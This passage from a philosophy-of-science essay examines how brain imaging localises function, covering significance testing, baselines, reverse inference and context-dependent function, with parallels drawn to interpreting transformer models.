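Karl Friston argued in 2012 that, because the difference is never exactly zero, small samples have an advantage in that trivial effects will not reach significance. Yarkoni (2012), in *Sixteen is not magic*, calls this advice dangerously wrong. Small samples miss real effects and exaggerate the ones that reach significance. In the example above, region B's true rise is 0.2%, but with 30 trials the measured rise must be at least 0.57%, nearly three times the true figure, to reach significance. With 500 trials, the rises in both regions reach significance, and the researcher can see that one is about five times the other. The sensible response is to collect the larger sample and report how large the effects are.

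Machery's reply to Klein also relies on the size of the changes. He says that researchers in practice test whether a difference is zero or nearly zero, because an ordinary experiment will rarely detect anything very small. If changes caused by doing the task are usually much larger than those that spread from elsewhere, then a detectable change is good evidence that a region is involved. The example with 30 trials has this form. Machery admits that the assumption is empirical, that there is no formal way to decide what counts as nearly zero, and that the assumption will be false for voxels right next to a region involved in the task.

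Klein accepts that this is the best strategy for answering him, but he has two worries about it. Nobody has a principled account of how large a change must be to matter, and there is little reason to be sure that the largest changes are the important ones. A large response may be a downstream effect of processing elsewhere, while a small one may be crucial. Klein gives the example of single cells in the hippocampus that can switch the surrounding tissue between very different firing patterns. If larger parts of the brain also work like this, a map of the largest responses would leave out the activity that causes the switch.

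Nanay suggested a test across regions, similar to Henson's, because dense connections affect all the regions being compared. Klein objects that such a test shows only that one region responds less than another, not that it doesn't respond at all. Nanay thinks that is usually enough, because most researchers want to show that a region is active and few want to show that one is inactive. I think he is right about what most researchers want to show, but a region can also respond more than its neighbours because it receives more of the spreading activity.

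Klein's position is more moderate than his title, since his doubts about brain images do not extend to fMRI in general. He treats the images as a guide to where further analysis is worthwhile, and says that this analysis rarely consists of simple significance tests. In the discussion with Machery, he suggested testing whether a response follows a predicted curve, which is a much riskier prediction than a rise in activity. In *Brain regions as difference-makers*, he later proposed that imaging can provide evidence that a region makes a difference to a psychological process, a weaker claim than that the process happens there. *Neuroimaging Without Localization* takes the similarly modest view that imaging provides weak evidence for theories of cognition and is most useful for suggesting new ones.

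*Severe tests in neuroimaging* (2014) is more optimistic. It applies a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, much like Coltheart's, that a claim must pass a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Merely finding that a region responds differently to faces and objects is weak evidence by this standard, because most of visual cortex would probably show such a difference with enough data. But dense connections do not predict that the face area will respond much more strongly to faces than to many other kinds of picture.

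The shape of a response can be informative in the same way. When Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues grouped voxels by the shape of their responses, the clusters made anatomical sense, matched across the two hemispheres and recurred from person to person. NIMH concludes that maps look sparse because of noise and overly strict models, not because function is localised. That is a fair explanation, but regions that all respond may well do different things if they respond in reliably different ways.

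### What the brain does at rest

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. A demanding task usually raises energy use by less than 5%, even in the regions that respond. *Two views of brain function* therefore distinguishes resting behaviour, in which people lie quietly and mostly daydream, from physiological rest, which the brain never reaches. A contrast between a task and rest leaves out everything the two have in common, which is most of the brain's activity.

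Raichle and colleagues drew attention to this activity in 2001. Imagers had noticed that certain regions became less active in many different tasks than they were at rest, among them the posterior cingulate cortex and parts of the medial frontal lobe. One explanation was that daydreaming activated these regions and the tasks interrupted it. To test this, Raichle and colleagues needed a definition of activation that did not depend on a second condition. They used the oxygen extraction fraction:

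$$\text{OEF} = \frac{\text{oxygen the tissue uses}}{\text{oxygen the blood delivers}}$$

When neurons become more active, blood flow rises by more than oxygen use does, so the fraction of delivered oxygen that the tissue uses falls. For example, if blood flow rises by 30% and oxygen use by 5%, a fraction of 0.40 falls to $0.40 \times 1.05/1.30 \approx 0.32$. If daydreaming were activating the posterior cingulate, the fraction there at rest should have been lower than the brain's average.

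The fraction was highly uniform across the brain in people who lay awake with their eyes closed. Raichle and colleagues concluded that this state is a true baseline, and that the regions in question support a "default mode of brain function" that demanding tasks suspend. Researchers now call these regions the default mode network.

But a uniform fraction shows only that oxygen supply matches demand everywhere. A region that is always busy could have a blood supply to match, so its fraction would look like any other region's. The result therefore gives researchers a physiological definition of baseline, but it does not show that rest is psychologically neutral.

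### When zero is not zero

The choice of baseline can decide whether a region appears to be active. Suppose a region's activity is 100 at rest, 95 while people do a memory task, and 90 while they judge whether digits are odd or even. Activity during the memory task is then below the baseline if the baseline is rest, but above it if the baseline is the digit task.

| Condition | Activity | Relative to rest | Relative to the digit task |
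|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 100 | 0 | +10 |
| Memory task | 95 | −5 | +5 |
| Digit task | 90 | −10 | 0 |

A researcher who uses rest as the baseline will report that the memory task deactivates the region, while one who uses the digit task as the baseline will report that the memory task activates it. Both have subtracted correctly from the same memory-task activity of 95. The usual BOLD signal has no absolute zero, so neither researcher sees the figures in the second column.

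Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, found this problem in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. Activity there was substantially higher during rest than during several simple tasks that could serve as alternative baselines. Using rest as the baseline reduced, eliminated or even reversed the sign of the apparent response to memory tasks. Damage to the medial temporal lobe severely impairs memory, so it would be wrong to conclude from a missing or reversed response that the region has no role in memory.

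Medial temporal activity during rest may also matter for memory. In *Medial temporal lobe BOLD activity at rest predicts individual differences in memory*, Wig, Grafton and colleagues scanned 50 young adults who alternated between rest and simple tasks. People whose medial temporal signal rose more at rest, relative to the tasks, did better on memory tests. This is only a correlation between people, but the resting activity is unlikely to be just noise.

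Rest causes different problems in language studies. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* explains that a person lying still is not reading, pressing buttons or concentrating on a task, so subtracting rest from a language task leaves the activity for all three in the result. Researchers also cannot monitor what the person is thinking during rest. If the person is silently rehearsing a conversation, the subtraction may remove some of the language activity.

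Comparing two tasks directly avoids some of this. In the table, the memory task exceeds the digit task by 5 whatever the level at rest. But the memory task could be engaging the region, or the digit task could be suppressing it. *Explorations of object and location memory using fMRI* found some regions that seemed to respond more when people remembered locations than when they remembered objects. Compared with baseline, many of these regions hardly responded to the location task, while the object task lowered their activity. The researchers removed these regions from their results. That makes sense if the baseline is a true zero, but Stark and Squire's findings make that hard to assume, and a region that one task suppresses more than another may still have something to do with the difference between the tasks.

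A region's BOLD signal can fall without the region doing less. *Task-evoked metabolic demands of the posteromedial default mode network* defines "deactivation" as a decrease relative to a chosen baseline, and compares the BOLD signal with measurements of glucose use, which, unlike BOLD, have an absolute scale. In the rear part of the default mode network, both fell during tasks that direct attention outwards. During working memory tasks, the BOLD signal there fell but glucose use rose, which suggests that the suppression itself uses energy.

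### An active brain that tasks disturb

The philosopher William Bechtel argued in 2013 that findings like these call for seeing the brain as endogenously active, meaning that it generates activity by itself and a stimulus changes activity already under way. Cognitive scientists often describe the mind instead as a series of reactions to a stimulus, in which each component processes its input, passes on the result and waits for the next input.

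Part of his evidence comes from people at rest. Their BOLD signals fluctuate slowly, and signals from regions that work together in tasks tend to fluctuate together. Bharat Biswal and colleagues had found this in 1995 for the motor areas of the two hemispheres in people lying still. Individual neurons also produce rhythms without outside stimulus. This organised activity would be hard to explain if the brain merely reacted to its inputs.

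Endogenous activity does not always spoil a contrast. We can write the signal on a trial as $y = e + r$, where $e$ is endogenous activity and $r$ is the response to the task. If $e$ varies independently of when trials occur, it averages out over many trials, like any other noise. Averaging is not enough if the task changes $e$, as when it stops people daydreaming, or if the size of $r$ depends on $e$. The second case is the familiar problem of pure insertion, except that the step that changes the others is something the brain was already doing.

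In *The Brain at Rest* (2014), Klein warns against equating activity at rest with activity in the default mode network, since the whole brain is active at rest. He prefers to think of rest as a state in which long-term processes dominate, and suggests that researchers can learn about brief responses from how they interact with these processes. Suppose a memory task raises a region's activity by 5 units on an ordinary day, but by only 2 after an hour of study, when the region is still consolidating what the person learned. The difference is evidence that the task and the consolidation affect each other in that region. Scanning only the task or only rest could not show this.

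Studying the brain at rest is not necessarily a better way to identify functions, though. Finn (2021) argues that researchers should rely on rest less, because task data are easier to interpret and more sensitive to the relation between brain and behaviour. She favours designs that allow self-generated activity but give the experimenter more control than rest does.

Researchers can still learn that a region responds more in one task than in another, and that the difference is large and follows a predicted pattern. They can't conclude that the task switched the region on, or that a region with no extra activity was doing nothing. Running raises a person's heart rate from perhaps 60 to 150 beats a minute, but the heart was already pumping blood before the run. Similarly, a brain region could perform a function all the time, and a task might only change how much of it the person needs.

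### Choosing a baseline in a model

A transformer has no activity between inputs, and running it twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. When it generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the next input, but this activity still begins with a prompt.

Dense connections are nevertheless as much of a problem in models as in brains. Each layer's input is the combined output of all the layers before it, so changing one word usually changes nearly every unit's value in later layers, even if only in the third decimal place. The only source of variation is the choice of texts, and a researcher can always run more. With enough sentences and non-words, a significance test would pick out almost every unit in the model. The localiser that AlKhamissi and colleagues used avoids this by ranking the units and keeping the top 1%, but it would keep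 1% whether or not those units differed much from the rest.

Zero is not a natural resting value either. Many units have averages far from zero on ordinary text, partly because the model adds learned constants, called biases, regardless of the input. Suppose a unit averages 8 over a large collection of text, 7 on arithmetic and 6 on computer code. Arithmetic activates the unit relative to zero or to code, but suppresses it relative to the average. Researchers face the same choice of baseline when they disable a unit and must decide what value to put in its place.

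Attention heads have a resting state of a sort. In the standard design, a head gives each available token a weight, and the weights have to add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the head's score for token $i$. When no token is relevant, the head's weights must still add up to 1, and in many models most of that weight goes to the first token. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues linked this pattern to a few extremely large activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, a couple of the 4,096 coordinates reach values near or above 1,000 at the first token, while a typical value is around 0.2. The large values hardly change from one text to another, and Sun and colleagues concluded that they act as biases.

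A single such coordinate can dominate a measurement. If one coordinate is 2,000 and the other 4,095 are 0.2, the large one accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of squares. A 1% change in it is 20, a hundred times the value of a typical coordinate. A researcher who ranked coordinates by raw activity or by raw change could therefore rank the same one first for grammar, arithmetic and French. Dividing each change by the coordinate's usual variation reduces the problem, as does leaving out the first token.

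More recent work suggests that transformers do not need these activations. Zihan Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding a gate that lets each attention head reduce its output to almost nothing greatly reduced both the very large values and the concentration of attention on the first token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released the same year, have an extra learned term in the denominator of the formula above, so the weights on the tokens can add up to less than 1. The activity of an idle head therefore depends on the model's design.

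Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of rest from brain imaging in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, where they look for the parts of image generators that respond to a concept such as a parachute. These models turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Li and colleagues say a model is in its task state when the prompt describes the concept, and in its resting state when the prompt is empty. They record the response of each linear module (a component that multiplies its input by a table of learned weights) throughout image generation in both states, and select the modules whose responses differ.

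But a model given an empty prompt still makes a picture. The difference in activity between the prompt "a parachute" and no text includes the model's response to any description as well as its response to parachutes. Some of the other methods that Li and colleagues review compare the concept with unrelated prompts. A prompt for a kite would be a stricter control, because a kite is also a fabric object in the sky, and a module that responded equally to both prompts would not be specific to parachutes.

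## What if the same region is active in many different tasks?

Several brain regions got their names from one experimental contrast but have since turned out to respond in many others. In 2000, Laurent Cohen and colleagues reported that a patch of the left fusiform gyrus was more active when people looked at words than at checkerboards. They concluded that it identifies the visual form of words, and it is still called the visual word form area.

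Cathy Price and Karl Friston objected in 2005 that the same patch responds in contrasts that have little to do with how words look. Klein lists some of their examples in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012). The patch is more active when people name pictures than when they read the names of objects, and more active when they make decisions about an object's use than about its size. It also responds when people name patches of colour. When people read braille by touch, it responds more to words than to non-words.

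Roberto Cabeza and Lars Nyberg found something similar in the parietal lobe when they reviewed 275 imaging studies in 2000. Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, quotes their remarks on area 7, which was consistently active in studies of attention, space perception, imagery and several kinds of memory. Researchers who studied attention usually attributed the activity to attention, those who studied perception attributed it to perception, and so on. Each explanation may be reasonable, but together they make it hard to know what to conclude when area 7 is active in another study.

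### What activity in Broca's area is worth

Reverse inference means using activity in a brain region or model component to infer which process is under way. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack describes the usual form of this inference and complains of an "epidemic" of it in imaging papers.

1. Area Z was active during this task.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were supposedly using process X.
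3. So people used process X in this task.

In one of his examples, people played an economic game in which they could punish a player who had cheated. Part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain associated with reward, was active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that people found punishing rewarding. In another, the striatum responded more when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that the rats found suckling more rewarding.

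The argument is invalid as it stands, in the same way that a wet street does not prove it has rained. It would be valid if area Z were active only when people used process X. Few regions, if any, are that specific, so Poldrack treats the activity as evidence and asks how strong it is. If $A$ stands for activity in the area and $X$ for use of the process, Bayes' theorem gives:

$$\frac{P(X \mid A)}{P(\text{not } X \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid X)}{P(A \mid \text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)}$$

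The last fraction is the odds, before anyone looks at the scan, that people used the process. The fraction before it, the Bayes factor, is the number we should multiply those odds by after seeing the scan.

Poldrack estimated the Bayes factor for a common inference, that a task involves language if Broca's area is active. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons that showed activity inside a 20-millimetre cube in the left frontal lobe.

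| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The cube was active in $166/869 \approx 19.1\%$ of the language comparisons and $199/2353 \approx 8.5\%$ of the others. The Bayes factor is therefore $0.191/0.0846 \approx 2.26$, which Poldrack rounds to 2.3. By a common convention, anything between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

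If a researcher thought beforehand that the task was as likely as not to involve language, the prior odds are 1 to 1. Finding Broca's area active raises them to 2.26 to 1, a probability of $2.26/3.26 \approx 0.69$. But people mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the process, and then the prior is lower. With a prior of 0.1, the odds rise from $1/9$ to $2.26/9 \approx 0.25$, a probability of $0.25/1.25 \approx 0.20$, so the task still probably did not involve language. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would take a Bayes factor of 81.

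Activity in a smaller region is stronger evidence of a particular mental process. When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, which would raise a prior probability of 0.1 to about 0.33. With a 40-millimetre cube, it fell to 1.7. The piece of cortex that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube.

None of these figures is very precise. BrainMap sorted comparisons by what each study was about, under broad headings such as "attention", "language" and "reasoning". People may well talk to themselves in a study of reasoning, so some of the 199 may really be cases of language, which would make the true Bayes factor higher. But the count also depends on which results reached significance. If every study were as large as those in which nearly the whole brain responded, the two percentages might be 95% and 90%, and the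 Bayes factor would drop to 1.06. Poldrack has since made the general point in terms of base rates. The more mental processes activate a region, the less we can infer from its activity about any one of them.

Even a strong statistical association between a region and a process may not make the process probable when the region is active. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth, another database of imaging results, to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. When critics said that they should have calculated probabilities instead of comparing z-scores, they answered that they only wanted to see whether the accumulated evidence supported the reverse inference. Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, replies that nobody can claim support for a reverse inference without caring how probable the process is, given the activity. The two measures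 can differ greatly, as they do for Poldrack's counts. If his comparisons were independent of each other, the difference between 19.1% and 8.5% would have a z-score of about 8.5, which is overwhelming evidence that Broca's area and language are associated. Yet with the same counts, activity in Broca's area raises a researcher's probability that language is involved only from 0.1 to 0.2.

Poldrack still thinks reverse inference is useful for suggesting hypotheses, and that researchers can often improve the prior. For example, Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, engage emotion more than impersonal ones do. They also found that people took longer to call the action appropriate than inappropriate when the dilemma was personal, and the reverse when it was impersonal. If the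 delay in personal dilemmas reflects a conflict with emotion, it gives researchers a reason to suspect emotion before they look at the scans.

### Comparing two explanations

Edouard Machery, who defended significance tests against Klein, has also defended reverse inference. He thinks researchers should read it as a comparison between two hypotheses about what people are doing, in which activity favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely:

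$$\frac{P(A \mid H_1)}{P(A \mid H_2)} > 1$$

A region's activity can help decide between two explanations of a task even if the region is active in many other tasks. Suppose a region is active in 60% of studies of silent speech, 60% of studies of music and 10% of studies of mental imagery. Its activity is a poor sign of speech in general. But if the only question is whether people solve a certain puzzle by talking to themselves or by picturing it, activity there favours talking by 6 to 1.

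Machery's version compares two named processes, so it also avoids the need to estimate how often Broca's area is active during processes other than language. Poldrack's version needs that estimate, which depends on which other process is under way. The figure of 8.5% is an average over whatever other experiments people happened to run and enter into BrainMap.

Comparing only two explanations supports a weaker conclusion. If people solve the puzzle by humming a tune to keep their place, the comparison will still favour talking over picturing, because nobody included music. How probable talking is after a ratio of 6 also depends on the starting odds. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 20 in favour of talking should end at 6 to 20, a probability of about 0.23. These limits seem acceptable when two theories already compete and each predicts a different process, as in many psychology experiments.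 But the comparison doesn't help a researcher who finds unexpected activity and wants to know what it means, which is the situation that worried Poldrack.

### Forward inference has the same problem

Klein thinks forward inference is unsound, although the name "reverse inference" suggests otherwise. He asks what could justify calling the word patch the visual word form area if it is active when people name colours and read braille.

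Activity in other tasks may mean that the region has several functions, including the one inferred from the original contrast, but it also casts doubt on that inference. Unlike a checkerboard, a printed word brings a sound and a meaning to mind. Since the patch also responds when people name pictures and colours, its response to words may have had more to do with retrieving a name than with the shapes of letters.

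Henson's version of forward inference avoids this problem because it is only used to infer how many processes are involved, which doesn't depend on how many other tasks activate the regions. It does assume that a single process will not use different regions in different conditions of the same experiment. Otherwise, one process could produce two patterns of activity. Henson lists this assumption among his open questions.

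### One abstract function per region

Price and Friston propose describing functions more abstractly. They think regions seem to do many things because psychologists describe tasks using the wrong cognitive ontology, or list of basic mental functions. They think a region's function should explain every pattern of activity it takes part in. All the tasks that activate the word patch involve linking perception to action, so Price and Friston propose that its function is "sensorimotor integration". Friston had already warned that the name "word-form area" could mislead, and he and Price doubt that any area is specifically devoted to the visual form of words.

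Klein explains the appeal of this with an example from computing. Many programs call the same subroutine for the fast Fourier transform, which converts a signal into the frequencies it contains. A program that compresses pictures uses it to find fine detail that can be discarded, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The subroutine has many functions if it is described by these uses, but it performs the same conversion in both programs. If brain regions were like this, activity in a region would reveal its function every time.

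"Sensorimotor integration" is a much weaker description. Price and Friston accept that other regions do it too, and Klein suspects that nearly all of the cortex does. So it can't explain why people use this patch for reading rather than another. Activity in the patch also couldn't count against any theory of reading, because every theory of reading involves some sensorimotor integration. In Bayesian terms, the posterior probability is close to 1, as Price and Friston wanted, but the prior was already close to 1, so the scan has added nothing.

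Klein also uses the pistons of a diesel truck to argue that there may be no suitable abstract description. Normally, a piston compresses what is in the cylinder until the fuel ignites, and passes the resulting force to the crankshaft. When the driver applies the engine brake, the wheels drive the piston instead, and the work of compressing air slows the truck. Which of these happens depends on things outside the piston, such as valve timing. Klein thinks the most general description would be that the piston speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps its speed steady, but this description also fits everything else under the bonnet.

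This is a little unfair to Price and Friston. "It compresses gas in a cylinder" also covers both cases and isn't true of the radiator, but it describes what the piston does locally and leaves out what it contributes to the truck. Similarly, "converts a signal into frequencies" is an informative description of the Fourier subroutine, even without referring to pictures or sound. Abstract descriptions seem to work better for the operation a part performs than for its contribution to the whole, and "sensorimotor integration" is too vague to describe an operation.

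### Restricting the inference to a context

Klein prefers to keep functions specific and say in which contexts they apply. A researcher can then argue as follows, where $R$ is a region and $C$ and $C'$ are contexts.

1. The function of $R$ in context $C$ is $F$.
2. $R$ is active in context $C'$.
3. $C'$ falls under $C$.
4. So the function of $R$ in $C'$ is $F$.

This inference is valid if the first premise holds throughout $C$, whatever $R$ does elsewhere. For example, an engineer who knows that the engine brake is off can say what the pistons are doing.

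A scan can establish the second premise, and the first needs the same kind of evidence as any claim about function. The third is hard to establish because there is no agreed list of contexts. Suppose that the word patch identifies word forms when people read, and that a new study finds it active while people add printed numbers. Someone looking at "7 + 5" is reading in the sense that they recognise printed symbols and know what to call them, but they are not reading words. Whether the third premise is true depends on whether this similarity or this difference matters to how the brain works, and the names of the tasks don't settle that. Klein notes that the same task can be described as reading the word "dog", reading an alphabetic word or simply reading.

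The same uncertainty applies to a single contrast. Kanwisher and colleagues took the fusiform face area's stronger response to faces than to houses as support for a module that recognises faces. Alumit Ishai, James Haxby and colleagues studied the same contrast and took it as support for a single recognition process spread over a wide area of cortex. On their view, recognising a face and recognising a house are two versions of one task, and a difference in activity shows only that they make different demands on that process. A localiser would pick out much the same voxels whichever view was right.

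| | Faces and houses are separate tasks | Faces and houses are versions of one task |
|---|---|---|
| Why the area responds more to faces | It performs a function that houses do not need | Faces make greater demands on a function that both need |
| What the result supports | A face module | A distributed recognition process |

Research on bilingual speakers has left a similar question unresolved. Part of the frontal lobe responds differently to grammar in a person's second language than in their first. This could be because the two languages have separate circuits, or because they share a circuit that processes the second language less efficiently.

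Klein ultimately uses "context" to mean the network of regions that a region is working with at the time. Researchers use tasks as a stand-in for networks because they assume that similar tasks engage similar networks. He points out that they can test this by comparing activity across the whole brain. He has done so informally for moral decisions, which consistently activate a set of regions that are also active when people imagine themselves in someone else's position. He infers that moral reasoning is a special case of this kind of social thinking. If so, the differences that Greene and colleagues found between personal and impersonal dilemmas reflect different demands on one network rather than separate pathways.

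But inferring a mental process from an active network is still a reverse inference. Networks may be more selective than regions, as Poldrack suggests, but that has to be shown for each network. Several regions in Klein's moral network also belong to the default mode network, which is active at rest.

### An area that represents motion and depth

Most of the evidence for context-sensitive functions comes from scans, where two functions could share a voxel without sharing any cells. The middle temporal area, or MT, is a better test case because researchers have recorded from its individual neurons in monkeys.

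Each neuron in MT, which textbooks describe as the brain's motion detector, fires most for a preferred direction and speed of movement, and less as the movement departs from them. Many of these neurons also fire most for a preferred depth, and less as the depth departs from it. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, explains that because the same neurons signal motion and depth in the same way, we can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part, or assign the two functions to different aspects of a neuron's firing.

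Burnston (2015), in *Perceptual Context and the Nature of Neural Function*, uses visual area MT to argue against absolutism, his term for the view that each area has a single description that explains its activity in every context. He traces absolutism back to the phrenologists and says both sides of the localisation debate have taken it for granted, so those who found an area doing several things concluded that localisation had failed. Burnston thinks localisation can succeed without absolutism, as long as researchers say which function an area has in which contexts. MT would then represent motion in some contexts and depth in others, and would still differ from neighbouring areas, which represent other things, or the same things in other contexts.

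Such a description can still support predictions. MT represents motion in a wide variety of displays, including moving dots and moving bars, so a researcher with a new moving display has good reason to expect that it will do so again. The usual complaint, that past experiments are no guide to the next if MT may do something different in every context, therefore seems too pessimistic. The generalisation about motion has limits, like most in biology, and an experiment outside them may reveal a function that nobody has listed. A contextualist also can't infer the function from the activity alone. When an MT neuron fires strongly, its firing rate alone doesn't show whether the stimulus has the neuron's preferred direction or its preferred depth.

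### Functions that are not tied to tasks

Rathkopf thinks the trouble starts when researchers define functions by experimental tasks. He agrees with Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez's well-known remark that the brain has no tennis forehand area. He thinks this is because a forehand is a behavioural task, and no area has a behavioural task as its main function.

His main example is the hippocampus. By 1984, one specialist could list 20 theories of its function. Some researchers had rats search for a platform hidden under cloudy water, found that the rats needed an intact hippocampus to remember where the platform was, and concluded that the hippocampus records a map of space. Others taught animals associations between smells and concluded that the hippocampus works out indirect relations between things. Still others damaged part of the hippocampus in rats, saw that the rats no longer stayed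 still near danger, and concluded that the hippocampus inhibits behaviour.

Researchers can always invent another task, so a list of functions of this kind has no natural end. Rathkopf doesn't object to using such functions to explain how the brain manages a particular task, but he objects that they can't explain why a region has its anatomy. By contrast, the discovery that the fatty sheath around a nerve fibre speeds up its signals explained both the sheath's material and its gaps. An endless list of functions doesn't explain anatomy so neatly. An abstract summary of the list doesn't either, for much the same reason as in Klein's criticism of Price and Friston. For example, some researchers say that the hippocampus predicts sequences, but others say the same of the whole brain, so this function doesn't explain why the hippocampus has a different anatomy from the rest of the brain.

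Rathkopf proposes describing a region by what it does to its inputs, in the form "the function of area $A$ is to transform signal $S$ in manner $W$". This description doesn't refer to behaviour, so it can apply across tasks, and even to activity that continues when a person has no task. It can also be as precise as the mathematics allows. For example, William Levy and colleagues built a model in which the hippocampus associates patterns so unlike each other that no other region can connect them. How well the model does this depends on how densely its neurons are connected and how strongly they inhibit each other, so the function explains features of the anatomy.

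Burnston argues that changing the kind of function assigned to a region does not save absolutism. For example, a single circuit that measured shifts between images could serve for both motion and depth, because motion shifts the image from one moment to the next and the shift between the two eyes' images is a cue to depth. But models that predict how MT responds to motion don't predict how it responds to depth, and the computations general enough to cover everything MT does are found almost everywhere in the brain. Burnston's argument partly assumes that no future model will do better, and one might, but for now the evidence favours his view.

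Even a successful description of a region's computation would not show what the region contributes to a task. To learn what the word patch contributes to reading, researchers must also find out where its inputs come from and which regions use its output. They also can't infer the computation from a contrast between conditions. Finding that a region is more active for words than for checkerboards doesn't show how it responds to other stimuli, and it leaves the region's inputs and outputs unmeasured.

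### Having a function without performing it

Barack tries to keep functions fixed without making them abstract. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. When a monkey looks at a still picture, MT has no motion to signal, but it still has the function of signalling motion, just as a French speaker can still speak French while talking to someone in English. On this view, MT is always competent to signal both motion and depth, and the context determines which it signals.

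Without a standard for competence, any region could be said to have the capacity to do anything. Barack suggests that the standard can come from evolution, development or learning, or from control processes that assemble a temporary circuit for the current task. A region's persistent failure to do something also counts against its competence to do it. For example, activity in the visual area MT never signals touch, so signalling touch is not one of MT's competences.

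A harder case is the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge injected rats with a drug that disrupted excitatory signals at different places along this region, then put them in either a quiet environment like their home cage or a noisy one with loud music. Injections at one end made the rats eat and drink, while injections at the other end made them push bedding about defensively, as frightened rats do. At many places in between, the environment determined which of these behaviours the injections caused. It sounds contradictory to say that the function of such a place is always to produce desire and also always to produce dread.

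Barack resolves this by distinguishing the context a region is in now from the context in which it would perform the function, which people usually treat as the same. A site in the middle of the nucleus accumbens always has the capacity to produce desire in quiet surroundings and dread in noisy ones, even while the music is playing. Similarly, a truck's pistons have the capacity to brake it while it is accelerating, though they aren't doing so.

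Burnston anticipated a reply like this. He said that anyone who wants to know what MT contributes to perception must still say what it contributes in each context, whatever it could have done in others. Barack answers that scientific explanations are general and have to allow for occasions when a part fails to do its job. Both seem right, and it isn't clear how much they disagree. Burnston would say that MT signals motion in one context and depth in another, and Barack would say that MT always has the capacity to signal motion in the first context and depth in the second, but they would predict the same firing in every experiment.

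Barack's version has an advantage when the brain itself changes. A person who stops looking at moving things and a person who has had a stroke may both have an MT that is not signalling motion, but only the second has lost a competence. Barack accepts that a region could also lose a competence when it changes networks. If joining one network cut a region's connection to the nerves that move the eyes, it would no longer be competent to help move them. He therefore ascribes competences relative to a network, which concedes a good deal to Klein. His version also doesn't help with reverse inference, since activity in a region with two competences doesn't show which one it is exercising.

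### Revising the list of mental functions

All of these accounts depend on knowing which tasks belong together, and some researchers have tried to find this out from the data. Klein describes a study by Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) of "cognitive control", the ability to direct one's own thoughts and actions. Psychologists have divided this ability into several components, including selecting a response, inhibiting a response, switching between tasks and holding information in working memory.

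1. They collected every paper in BrainMap with a contrast meant to isolate one of the components.
2. For each component, they mapped how likely such a contrast was to activate each part of the brain.
3. They tested how well a classifier could tell the patterns for each pair of components apart, and used bilingual language tasks as a comparison.

The classifier could easily distinguish all the components from the language tasks, and most of them from each other. It was significantly less accurate for task switching. Lenartowicz and colleagues considered several explanations, including that task switching is not a separate mental function and should be removed from the list. They also could not assign each of the other components its own region, because their patterns overlapped a good deal even where the classifier could tell them apart.

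Task switching might also have done badly because the contrasts in the database did not control for the other steps it involves. Someone who switches tasks has to remember the new rule, suppress the old response and select another. Without controls for these steps, switching would look like a mixture of the other components even if it also involved a process of its own. Successful classification is open to doubt too. If studies of working memory tend to use letters and studies of inhibition tend to use arrows, a classifier might distinguish the two by what participants saw.

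Later work has used larger databases and pursued broader goals. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) recommend using tools from biomedical informatics to build a formal cognitive ontology, with explicit relations between concepts. Poldrack's model for this in 2006 was the Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do. Other work has used large collections of results to improve reverse inference. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* notes that most earlier decoders, which are programs that infer mental states from scans, were very accurate at telling specific stimuli or tasks apart, but there was little evidence that they would work for new laboratories, designs or groups of people. *Decoding brain activity* instead uses Neurosynth to estimate what activity anywhere in the brain implies about a broad range of mental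 processes.

*Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* starts from the problem that a groove in the parietal lobe, often studied for its role in spatial attention, is also active in mathematics, cognitive control, social thinking and language. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* argues for decoding across many studies, because a decoder that has to choose among many processes can provide some evidence that a region's activity is specific to one of them, which an ordinary contrast cannot.

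These projects provide better numbers for Poldrack's formula, and they can use patterns across the whole brain instead of the single cube he used. In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Burnston doubts that the projects can also correct the list of functions. The databases label each study with the function its researchers thought they were measuring, and if those labels are wrong, a decoder will learn to reproduce them. He adds that the results so far have confirmed that regions serve many functions and that any function involves many regions, but haven't shown which categories should replace the old ones.

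His alternative is to treat functions such as "memory" and "attention" as rough guides to which differences between tasks might matter, not as explanations of behaviour. He would explain behaviour by the information processing that a particular task requires, so he thinks a better classification of tasks is more urgent than a better list of mental functions.

Burnston's criticism is fair for categories that nobody has thought of yet, since no study in the database has the right label. It is less convincing for categories that already exist. If a classifier can't tell two labels apart in a large collection of good studies, that is some reason to merge them, but researchers would need an experiment to find out whether the two really differ. For task switching, they could compare people who alternate between two tasks with people who repeat one, while keeping the number of rules to remember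 and responses to suppress the same in both groups. If a distinct and repeatable pattern remained, that would justify keeping task switching on the list.

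## Can a part be active and informative without being used?

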